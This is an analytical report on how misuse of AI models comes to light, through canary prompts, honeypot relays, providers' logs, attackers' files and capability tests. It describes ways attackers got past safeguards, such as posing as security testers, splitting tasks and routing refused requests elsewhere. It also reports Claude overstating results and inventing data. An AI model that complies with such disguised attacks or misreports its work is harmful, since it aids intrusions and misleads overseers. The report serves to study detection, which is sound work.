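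Other people's routing services then began to send traffic through the relays. About 2 billion tokens passed through them, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex from 398 projects or machines. The researchers found 99 leaked credentials in this traffic. Most of the programmers were presumably not attackers and did not know that a decoy was carrying their work. They may have chosen a cheap service for reaching a model and had no way to see where it sent their requests.

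In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking for approval. Anthropic found that even its experienced Claude Code users worked this way in only a little over 40% of sessions. The two samples involve different products, and people who buy access through unofficial relays may be less cautious in general. Still, a company studying its own customers could easily miss this group, because the provider receives their requests under the relay operator's key, and 398 projects could look like one very busy customer.

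The researchers also leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups where people trade API access. Strangers used it to process 100 million tokens. In the provider's records, all of this would appear as the key owner's use.

Decoys can attract only people who use other people's servers or keys. Someone who downloads a model to write phishing emails on a home computer has no reason to visit one. Skilled attackers may also recognise decoys. Censys identified the suspicious Amazon hosts by counting services, and an attacker could do the same.

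Scans and decoys also contaminate each other's data. Decoys made up perhaps half of Censys's first total. Censys would also have sent its two questions to any decoy that its filter missed, and the decoy's operator would have logged a stranger probing an AI server for its instructions.

### Planted prompts

Scans and decoys cannot show what a provider does with the text its customers send. To investigate this, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a canary token, a piece of bait that alerts its owner when someone accesses it.

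The bait included web addresses, passwords and keys to AWS accounts that Dragos controlled. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret appeared in only one request, to one provider. If a link planted in one prompt was opened a week later, some person or program must have seen that prompt, and the researchers could look up which route it had taken. McDaniel's *Dragos Canary Study* (2026) puts the number of routes traced at about 2,000.

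The results Dragos published on 19 November fall into two easily confused groups. In some cases intruders stole text from providers, and in the others companies kept or passed on text they had promised not to.

#### Theft from providers

Dragos found signs of intruders at three or more companies that host models. McDaniel reports that none of the companies knew until the researchers told them. In the most serious case, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the intruders took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The planted prompts had travelled alongside real customers' prompts, which the intruders almost certainly copied too. The earliest breach began in mid-July, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt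 Theft*.

The thieves also used the stolen keys to try to switch on models in Amazon Bedrock. If the keys had belonged to a real company, any prompts the thieves then sent would have appeared in AWS's records as that company's use.

These thefts are weak evidence of whether the hosts kept their retention promises. Moore noticed that a provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model processed them, which suggests that the intruders copied text as it arrived. A provider offering zero data retention (ZDR) could delete every prompt on time and still lose them all to an intruder reading incoming requests. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the remark that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

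#### Broken retention promises

The evidence on retention comes mainly from one Chinese AI laboratory, which the published summaries do not name. UA.News reports that the laboratory's systems opened links planted in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so the marking evidently did not prevent this. The higher share may only mean that the marked requests took different routes.

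Opening a link days after a request is better evidence that someone stored the prompt than opening it immediately, because a program might check a web address while the model is still answering. McDaniel reports that automated visitors returned to the links on a schedule, two or three days after a request, whichever gateway had carried it. A system that had deleted the prompt after answering could not have done that. According to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*, a visitor in China opened one link 24 days after Moore sent it, and several devices opened it afterwards. Another link turned up in a Chinese company's internal chat, which suggests that a person had read the prompt or at least copied from it.

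It is less clear who broke the promise. A customer who asks a gateway for zero data retention (ZDR) relies on the gateway's list of vendors that claim not to keep text. Some American vendors resold the Chinese laboratory's models, and requests sent to them triggered the same visits to the links. These vendors might have stored nothing themselves but passed every prompt to the laboratory, which had made the customer no promise.

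Moore also found resellers on one marketplace that could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. To trace this, he sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and noted which routes led to someone using the bait. An earlier test of unofficial gateways had similar results, with 17 of 400 free services using AWS keys that researchers had planted in the traffic, according to Help Net Security.

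McDaniel reports that one gateway forwarded traffic to a marketplace it did not disclose to customers, and that several hundred of the 2,000 routes ran through a system nobody could identify. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which would lengthen the clerk's 400-token exchange to 1,400 tokens.

#### What the companies admitted

OpenRouter responded three days after Dragos published. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it says it dropped three providers and withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints (individual model services on its gateway), in some cases only as a precaution. It also says that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it notified every customer who might be affected.

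It also links to notices from three vendors. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*, the vendors describe three quite different failures.

| Vendor | What it says happened | Requests affected | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Three open-weight models: MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | June and July |
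| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that was processing requests | One DeepSeek model, for requests from OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent requests to the API of MiniMax, a Chinese company that makes its own models | Some MiniMax requests | 28 May to 11 November |

ENTER.CO identifies these as the three providers that OpenRouter dropped, but this is unconfirmed. Network Security Magazine says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three, and OpenRouter's notice does not connect the vendors to the removals.

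Novita's account matters most for retention promises because the exposure did not involve a break-in. For more than five months, a configuration error sent some customers' text to a company they had not chosen. Customers could not have learned this from Novita's privacy policy at the time, however carefully it was written.

#### How far the results reach

The study proves that some vendors failed, but it does not show how common such failures are or, as Techno-Science points out, that every AI provider leaks its customers' conversations. ENTER.CO reports that the prompts went through OpenRouter, which would mean that the study did not test direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic. Moore recommends self-hosting a model where possible, or else dealing directly with a major provider. That advice may be sound, but it is not evidence of how well major providers keep their promises.

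Untouched bait does not show that a route doesn't retain prompts, because a company could store every prompt for a year and never open a link or try a password. The method detects only careless or greedy readers, and the number of tests per route limits how well it detects even those. Two million prompts over 2,000 routes is about 1,000 each. If a vendor's staff or software acted on one prompt in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 planted prompts would reveal it is 63%. If they acted on one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10%.

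Much of the published commentary also comes from companies with something to sell. Dragos is a security company, and McDaniel works for GitGuardian, whose software stops employees from pasting passwords into prompts. This commercial interest does not weaken the evidence from the canaries, which led OpenRouter to drop three of its own suppliers. But it is a reason to be cautious about broader statements, such as McDaniel's claim that once a secret is in a prompt, it belongs to whoever handles the prompt next.

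The most useful result for a study of AI use is that a vendor, a reseller or a laboratory in another country may hold a copy of a customer's prompts. A customer who buys zero data retention (ZDR) through a gateway might reasonably assume that no such record exists.

OpenRouter plans to run tests like Moore's continuously and to require validation before any of the 125 endpoints can regain the ZDR label. Repeated testing would catch new routing mistakes much sooner than Novita caught its own. It would be less effective against a vendor that stores text on purpose, because one that expects the test can keep the prompts without opening the links.

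## Misuse cases and how each came to light

Most detailed accounts of people deliberately misusing AI come from the companies whose models they used. Somebody had to notice each case and then decide to publish it, and both steps favour some kinds of misuse over others. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) dates the report to 10 September.

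Larger samples have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to write malware. That share may not hold for all criminals who use AI, because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. If the safeguards detect malware more easily than a polite letter to a fraud victim, malware writers will be overrepresented.

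Cases have come to light mainly through the provider's logs, the victim's systems, the attacker's own files and harmful output in circulation.

### The provider's logs

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. Over the ten days after detection, it banned accounts as it found them and notified some of the affected organisations. It published its account in November.

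The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and only the sustained activity eventually set off an alarm. The case supports the argument that providers need to look across many requests. Anthropic gives no start date for the operation, so readers cannot tell how long it ran before anyone noticed.

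Anthropic held the logs, so it could describe in detail how the work was split between Claude and people. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results.

Logs of this kind also contain false claims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work, so an investigator who counted every success it reported would have counted too many break-ins. Anthropic also said that it could see only the group's use of Claude. It found signs that the operators had passed their access on to other teams, whose later work might not appear in its logs.

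The September 2026 report describes a larger operation by Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, who targeted roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic describes three successful attacks, in which the operators stole student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not say how it first noticed them.

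The report gives more detail about how other kinds of case came to light. It credits Anthropic's own detection or investigations for seven of the nine influence operations and all six weapons cases it describes. Anthropic learned of the other two influence operations through tips, one from OpenAI about a repeat offender in Kenya and one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A company's report will mostly contain cases the company found itself, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often outsiders find misuse first.

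The report comes closer to a count once or twice. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. A search like this is more informative than a list of alerts because it also records harmless cases. Anthropic's search could cover only traffic that the company could read and link to an institution.

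### Where the provider's logs fall short

In one of the biology cases, a platform used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide the content of its users' requests. The case came to light after a safety classifier, in May 2026, blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found that the platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude.

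Anthropic could still learn a good deal, partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside the ZDR service, which showed their work on the software. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through companies with ZDR. The developers had also arranged for another company's model to handle requests Claude would refuse, so the most worrying requests were the least likely to remain in Anthropic's records.

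Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm. It also had a motive to draw the lesson it did, because it had its own 30-day retention rule to defend. Still, this is the clearest published example of people using zero data retention (ZDR) to conceal work that a provider had tried to stop.

The report also describes attacks run on stolen API keys. A French-speaking activist used only such keys to attack European political parties and media for a month. The software rotated between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A study of what businesses do with Claude could have counted both as ordinary business use.

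Even a complete and correctly labelled log may not reveal misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, which probably gave investigators the context that the conversations lacked.

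Anthropic has also found misuse by other AI companies' customers in its own logs. It accuses the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their users' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. Anthropic thinks one user was probably linked to the Chinese military. That user believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing camera footage of a particular person, but the request went to Claude, and Anthropic read it.

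Reuters reports these claims as accusations, and Anthropic competes with both laboratories. If accurate, the claims give a rare look at how some people use Chinese models. The sample does not represent Chinese users in general, because DeepSeek selected requests that came through certain programming tools and Anthropic could read only what the companies chose to forward.

### The victim's systems

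A victim's records show what an intruder did, but they may not show whether a person or a model did it. A bank's server, for example, logs a command and the address it came from, but the command looks the same whether a criminal typed it, copied it from a website or had an agent send it. Investigators can solve a break-in without learning that AI was involved.

The September report describes a group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage. The group used Claude against Ukrainian and European targets and reached some victims through hotel internet services. Microsoft had reported on the method of theft in July 2026, and two months later Anthropic described how the group had used Claude to build, run and repair its tools. A security company examining infected computers would find the tools, but not the conversations in which somebody asked a model to write them.

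Occasionally attackers leave their prompts in the tool, where investigators can read them. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that officials had received emails carrying a malicious program that queried an AI model while it ran. The program's code contained fixed prompts, which it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, through a service hosted by Hugging Face. CERT-UA linked the emails, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group.

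The misused open-weight model in this case ran on a vendor's servers. A month later, the security company ESET announced ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) that it had found on a public site where people upload suspicious files. The ransomware wrote its code with an OpenAI open-weight model running through Ollama, and its prompts were also in the program. Researchers at New York University then said that this apparent case of self-hosted misuse was their own laboratory prototype. Nobody had reported a victim.

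In both examples, a program called a model after delivery. If the attacker had asked the model to write the whole program in advance, investigators would have found only the finished code.

### The attacker's own files

Misuse can also come to light when attackers are careless with their records. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used commercial AI models to help break into nine Mexican government agencies. According to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*, researchers discovered this only when they recovered material from servers the attacker controlled. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* dates the recovery to late February and credits the Israeli company Gambit Security.

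Gambit published its first findings on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Its researchers could describe the attacker's Spanish prompts and Claude's replies. A news report on the findings, quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, says that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent and later complied. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. This sequence suggests that Anthropic learned at least the full extent of the operation from outsiders. Anthropic's September report covers the same months but does not name the Mexican breach.

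Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, examined the part of the material about a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area, which included more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January. Without being told to look for industrial equipment, Claude then identified one server as a possible route to the systems that run the water supply. The attempt to get in through that server failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

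The attacker's files covered the use of two providers' models, whereas each provider's logs would have covered only its own. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed stolen data and wrote structured reports in Spanish.

They may also have lasted longer. If the attacker reached Claude through an API account with the usual 30-day limit, then by the time Gambit published, Anthropic would already have deleted any unflagged text from before about 25 January, which covers the first month of the campaign. Live Science reports that the attacker used Claude Code, but people can use that with either an API key or a subscription, so the report doesn't show whether this was an API account.

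The evidence also has weaknesses. Check Point says that Gambit found a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. They had reason to play it down, but an attacker's files are also imperfect evidence of success. Stolen data on the attacker's server is better evidence than a model's report of having stolen it. If Claude exaggerated its results here, as it did in the 2025 espionage case, some of the break-ins it recorded may have been smaller than they appear.

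This method finds only people who leave their files where researchers can get to them, but it does not depend on which model they used. If the attacker in the Mexican case had run an open-weight model, Gambit might still have recovered much the same scripts, and perhaps the prompts.

### Output in circulation

All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner group, researched Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic and reported that Wagner had created and funded the station. Its tip led Anthropic to an account in the capital, Bangui, where a Russian speaker was using Claude to produce pro-Russian content for the station. Most of it read like the work of a local journalist. Listeners could hear the broadcasts, but only Anthropic's logs showed that Claude had written them and that the user had asked it to remove signs of AI writing.

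AI-generated images can be easier to recognise than text. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, investigated AI-generated images. Many offenders ran the image generators on their own machines. In one month, users of a single dark-web forum posted 20,254 AI-generated images. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 were.

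The IWF reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then produce images offline, where nobody could detect them. The charity found the images because people shared them, so its figures leave out images that offenders made and kept. The figures also can't be used to count offenders, since one person can produce thousands of images. The charity later confirmed 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024.

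Prompts to a model on private hardware can come to light when the user shares the output. In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, to make abuse images. Instagram had reported an account that he allegedly used to distribute such images. Police seized his laptop, and prosecutors described the explicit prompts he had allegedly typed.

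### How much survives on each route

The table compares the cases by route. "First evidence" means whatever led to the public account.

| Case | Route used | First evidence | Who read the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic's monitoring | Anthropic |
| Chinese-speaking group, about 50 targets | Claude, with many agents in parallel | Not stated | Anthropic |
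| Life-science platform, May 2026 | Reseller accounts and a ZDR service | A blocked request | Anthropic, in part |
| Mexican agencies and water utility | Claude Code and OpenAI's models | Files on the attacker's servers | Gambit and, for the utility, Dragos; Anthropic investigated |
| Emails to Ukrainian officials, 2025 | Open-weight model at a vendor | The malicious program | CERT-UA |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Claude account | Research into the station | Anthropic |
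| Dark-web abuse images, 2023 | Mostly open image models, often on private machines | Images on a forum | Nobody, for most of the images |
| Wisconsin prosecution, 2024 | Image model on a private machine | Shared images | Police |

Accounts based on providers' logs are the most detailed. They can cover a group's activity over weeks, list its failed attempts and include estimates of how much work the model did. Accounts from other sources usually describe a single tool, server or person. CERT-UA, for example, could read a few fixed prompts but could not see how the attackers had developed the program or what else they had asked the model.

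One case in the September report shows the limits of what a provider can see. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic could describe the platform in detail, including how the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a file on any phone number. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it. Anthropic does not say whom the system has been used against, though the Malian service presumably has a record.

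In the other case, a Chinese researcher used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences and connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could see the connection, but its report does not describe anything the researcher asked the internal model.

None of these cases gives a full reconstruction of the prompts an attacker sent to a language model running on their own hardware. The New York prototype comes closest, but it was an experiment. The Wisconsin case shows that police can recover prompts sent to a locally run model when they have the machine.

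### Little happens, or little is seen

There are few public accounts of serious misuse of self-hosted language models. Attackers may seldom use these models because commercial ones are better, or they may use them often with hardly anyone in a position to notice.

Nobody with good data defends the first reading outright, though several groups lean towards it. Many members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied saw little added danger in freely modifiable models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that existing research was too thin to show how much risk open models add beyond that of older tools. Dragos says that it does not see autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems, despite the public alarm, and that current models bring no new abilities specific to such systems. Its judgement is about AI generally, but the company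 sells protection against these attacks and has little reason to understate them.

The behaviour of the people Anthropic caught also supports this reading. They stole keys, invented identities, paid resellers and returned after bans to use a model whose provider kept records of them. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. None of this would have been necessary if a model on a laptop had given them equally good results.

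But those are the people who wanted Claude. Anyone satisfied with a local model would not appear in Anthropic's logs, so the logs can't show how many such people there are. Some of the evidence is also becoming dated, because open-weight models have become more competitive since most of these operations took place. An attacker choosing a model now probably has better free options than one who chose a year ago.

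The IWF accepts the second reading for abuse images, where it has direct evidence that offenders work offline. SentinelLABS comes close to accepting it for language models in its warning about exposed servers. Parts of Anthropic's report also support it, such as the case of the Malian platform. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people regard unmonitored ones as dangerous, but the platform kept running after Anthropic's ban regardless of that interest.

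A small calculation shows why the scarcity alone can't settle the matter. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 serious operations with providers' models and another 1,000 with self-hosted ones. Suppose also that providers catch 10% of the first group, and that victims, leaked files and circulating output separately expose 1% of both. The public would then hear of

1,000 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.99) = 109 operations on providers' models

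1,000 × 0.01 = 10 operations on self-hosted models

About 92% of known cases would involve a provider's model, even though misuse was equally common with provider and self-hosted models. These discovery rates are assumptions. If 0.1% of self-hosted misuse were discovered instead of 1%, the public would hear of only one such case, and readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that self-hosted misuse hardly happens.

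To tell the two readings apart, researchers need cases found by a method that works equally well on both routes. Seized computers are the best candidate. Police examine many devices in fraud, hacking and abuse investigations, and they could record whether the suspect had used AI, which model, and whether it ran on the device or through an account. Suppose 40 devices showed AI use in a crime, and a local model had been used on four of them. The local share would be about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 24%. This estimate would be rough and would miss careful criminals who encrypt or wipe their disks, but it would still be better than comparing Anthropic's case list with a near-empty list of local-model cases.

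Companies that investigate break-ins could do the same with attackers' servers. Gambit's discovery is one case, and it involved commercial models. Finding Claude and GPT sessions but no local models on the next 50 recovered servers would strongly support the first reading, while finding an open-weight model installed on a third of them would strongly support the second.

Providers could help by tracking users after banning them. Anthropic already tracks signs that banned groups are returning. When a group disappears from Claude but keeps publishing on its fake websites or updating its tools, it has presumably moved to another provider or to a model on its own machines. By sharing these signs with rivals, as Anthropic says it does, a provider could find out whether the group had moved to one of them. If no rival found it, the group would most likely be running a model itself, though it might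 also be using an account that nobody had yet connected to it.

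## Laboratory tests of what unmonitored models could be used for

When a banned user moves to a model on a private machine, no provider can see what that person asks. Researchers can still download the same model and measure what it could do for someone who means harm. Such a test measures capability, which is different from how often people misuse the model:

extra harmful successes = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

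A laboratory test can estimate how much a model raises the success rate of a crime, but not how many people will attempt it. If a model raises the rate from 1% to 2%, it adds 0.1 successes on average when ten people try and 100 when 10,000 try, but the test result would be the same in both cases.

If a model fails at a task even with expert help, few people are likely to be using it for that task, however many want to. A low score sets an upper limit on the model's capability only if the testers tried as hard as the most determined user would.

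*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capability as one of four factors that determine the likelihood and severity of harm. The others are where people deploy the model, who wants to misuse it, and how well society can resist harm or recover from it. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped write the framework.

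### How far open models trail on cyberattacks

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap with the best closed models had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

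One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that usually require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at the highest level, so the average reflects routine skills more than the rarest ones.

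In the other test, the model starts with access to a simulated company network called The Last Ones and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track during a long task.

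A lag measured in months can be used to predict when open models will catch up only if progress is steady. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, open models would reach the level of these two models between August and November, but AISI warns that its result does not show whether they will.

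Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, still fell well short of the newest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser component, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

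The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, but people who use the public versions have to get past them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The help an ordinary criminal can get from open and closed models may therefore differ less than the scores suggest.

### Worst-case tests before release

People can remove the safeguards in a downloadable model, so testing how often the published version refuses harmful requests is a poor guide to what it could eventually do. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by making a version as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity and comparing it with other models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and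 a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

In biology, the strengthened model scored one point higher than o3, then a leading closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. The two models performed about equally on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. In cybersecurity, no model tested completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

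Wallace and colleagues did not strengthen the rival open models in the same way. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it does not undermine their conclusion that the release added little risk. They acknowledge a more serious weakness. If each release is acceptable as long as it is only slightly more capable than the last, five releases that each add four points to a score would raise it by 20 without any developer making a large jump.

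Meta's assessment of Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model it released in August 2026, relied more on comparison with other models. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta rates the biological and chemical risk as "moderate or lower" based on its own tests. It inferred the same rating for cyber risk because Glimmer is generally weaker than an earlier Meta model with that rating. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Glimmer scored 37.0%, while two open models of similar size scored 33.7% and 43.5%, and the much larger Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. The card mentions no test of a copy strengthened for harmful use.

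Meta released a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because users can modify open weights, and says it passed the company's release criteria. Mint reports no scores, and outsiders can't tell from a pass alone how close a model came to failing.

### A laboratory trial with novices

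Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people rather than scoring the model, as all the tests above do. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together represent how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

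Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without AI or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had little chance of detecting even a substantial effect.

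The results for individual steps were more informative. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

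The trial also shows that models' test scores poorly predict what a beginner can do with their help. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on laboratory troubleshooting. But in the trial, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

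The participants used hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, so in that respect they were like someone using an open model without safeguards. The models were also roughly as capable as the best open ones of the time, judging by the SecureBio tests, on which the strengthened gpt-oss matched o3, one of the models in the trial.

The trial's models are less comparable to the open models of 2026. AISI's report, using external data, estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. On that basis, an open model released in June 2026 would be about as capable as a closed one released between October 2025 and February 2026, after the trial had ended. The best open models of 2026 could therefore help a novice more than the trial's models did, and their effect could exceed the upper estimate of 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn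 against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The work was probably also easier than it would be for a real attacker because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, describes information from a model as one small step towards an attack. The attacker would also have to get the materials, make the agent work and release it.

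### What the testers decide in advance

In each test, the researchers decide who makes the attempt, how long they keep trying and what help they have, all of which users decide for themselves outside the laboratory.

| Test | Who tries | How long | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | The model alone | Five attempts per task, each with a token limit | A setup not tuned to get the most from open models |
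| The Last Ones | The model alone, already inside the network | Ten runs, each with a limit of 100 million tokens | A network with no defenders or penalties for raising an alarm |
| OpenAI's test of gpt-oss | OpenAI's researchers, playing a skilled attacker | Further training, then repeated attempts | Basic browser and command-line tools |
| Novice trial | Paid volunteers | 39 sessions of four hours | The internet, hosted models and an equipped laboratory |

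None of these designs can show whether anyone wants to try. The volunteers in the trial were paid by the hour and knew that their work was safe and legal. Someone working alone on a weapon would have neither the pay nor that assurance, but might have a much stronger motive. Guerra raises the possibility that a model could motivate someone to cause harm, an effect that a test with willing volunteers can't measure.

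Repeated attempts can make success much more likely. K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and the runs were independent, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Runs are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

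Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed on a live system. Repeated attempts against a real network would also not be independent, because the network could respond after the first failure.

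A user can also get better results from a model by connecting it to specialist software or having several copies share the work. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such arrangements improved results, and list their own basic setup as a limitation. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them. A model can therefore become more capable after its release without any change to its weights.

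### The last point at which a developer can act

If the provider of a closed model discovers misuse, it can ban accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes Anthropic's discovery of the biology cases in its September 2026 threat report partly to Claude running on a system the company oversees. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these options. It can release a better version, but it cannot recall the old copies or make anyone switch.

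A test before release therefore has to find much of what a closed model's developer could learn from months of monitoring. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open models should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for this reason. The agencies published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, when Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The agencies found that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

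A developer can also keep a model closed, as Meta has done with Muse Wonder, which is more advanced than Muse Spark Open. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not release its most advanced technology openly, for security and performance reasons. Holding a model back improves security less if a rival has already released an equally capable one.

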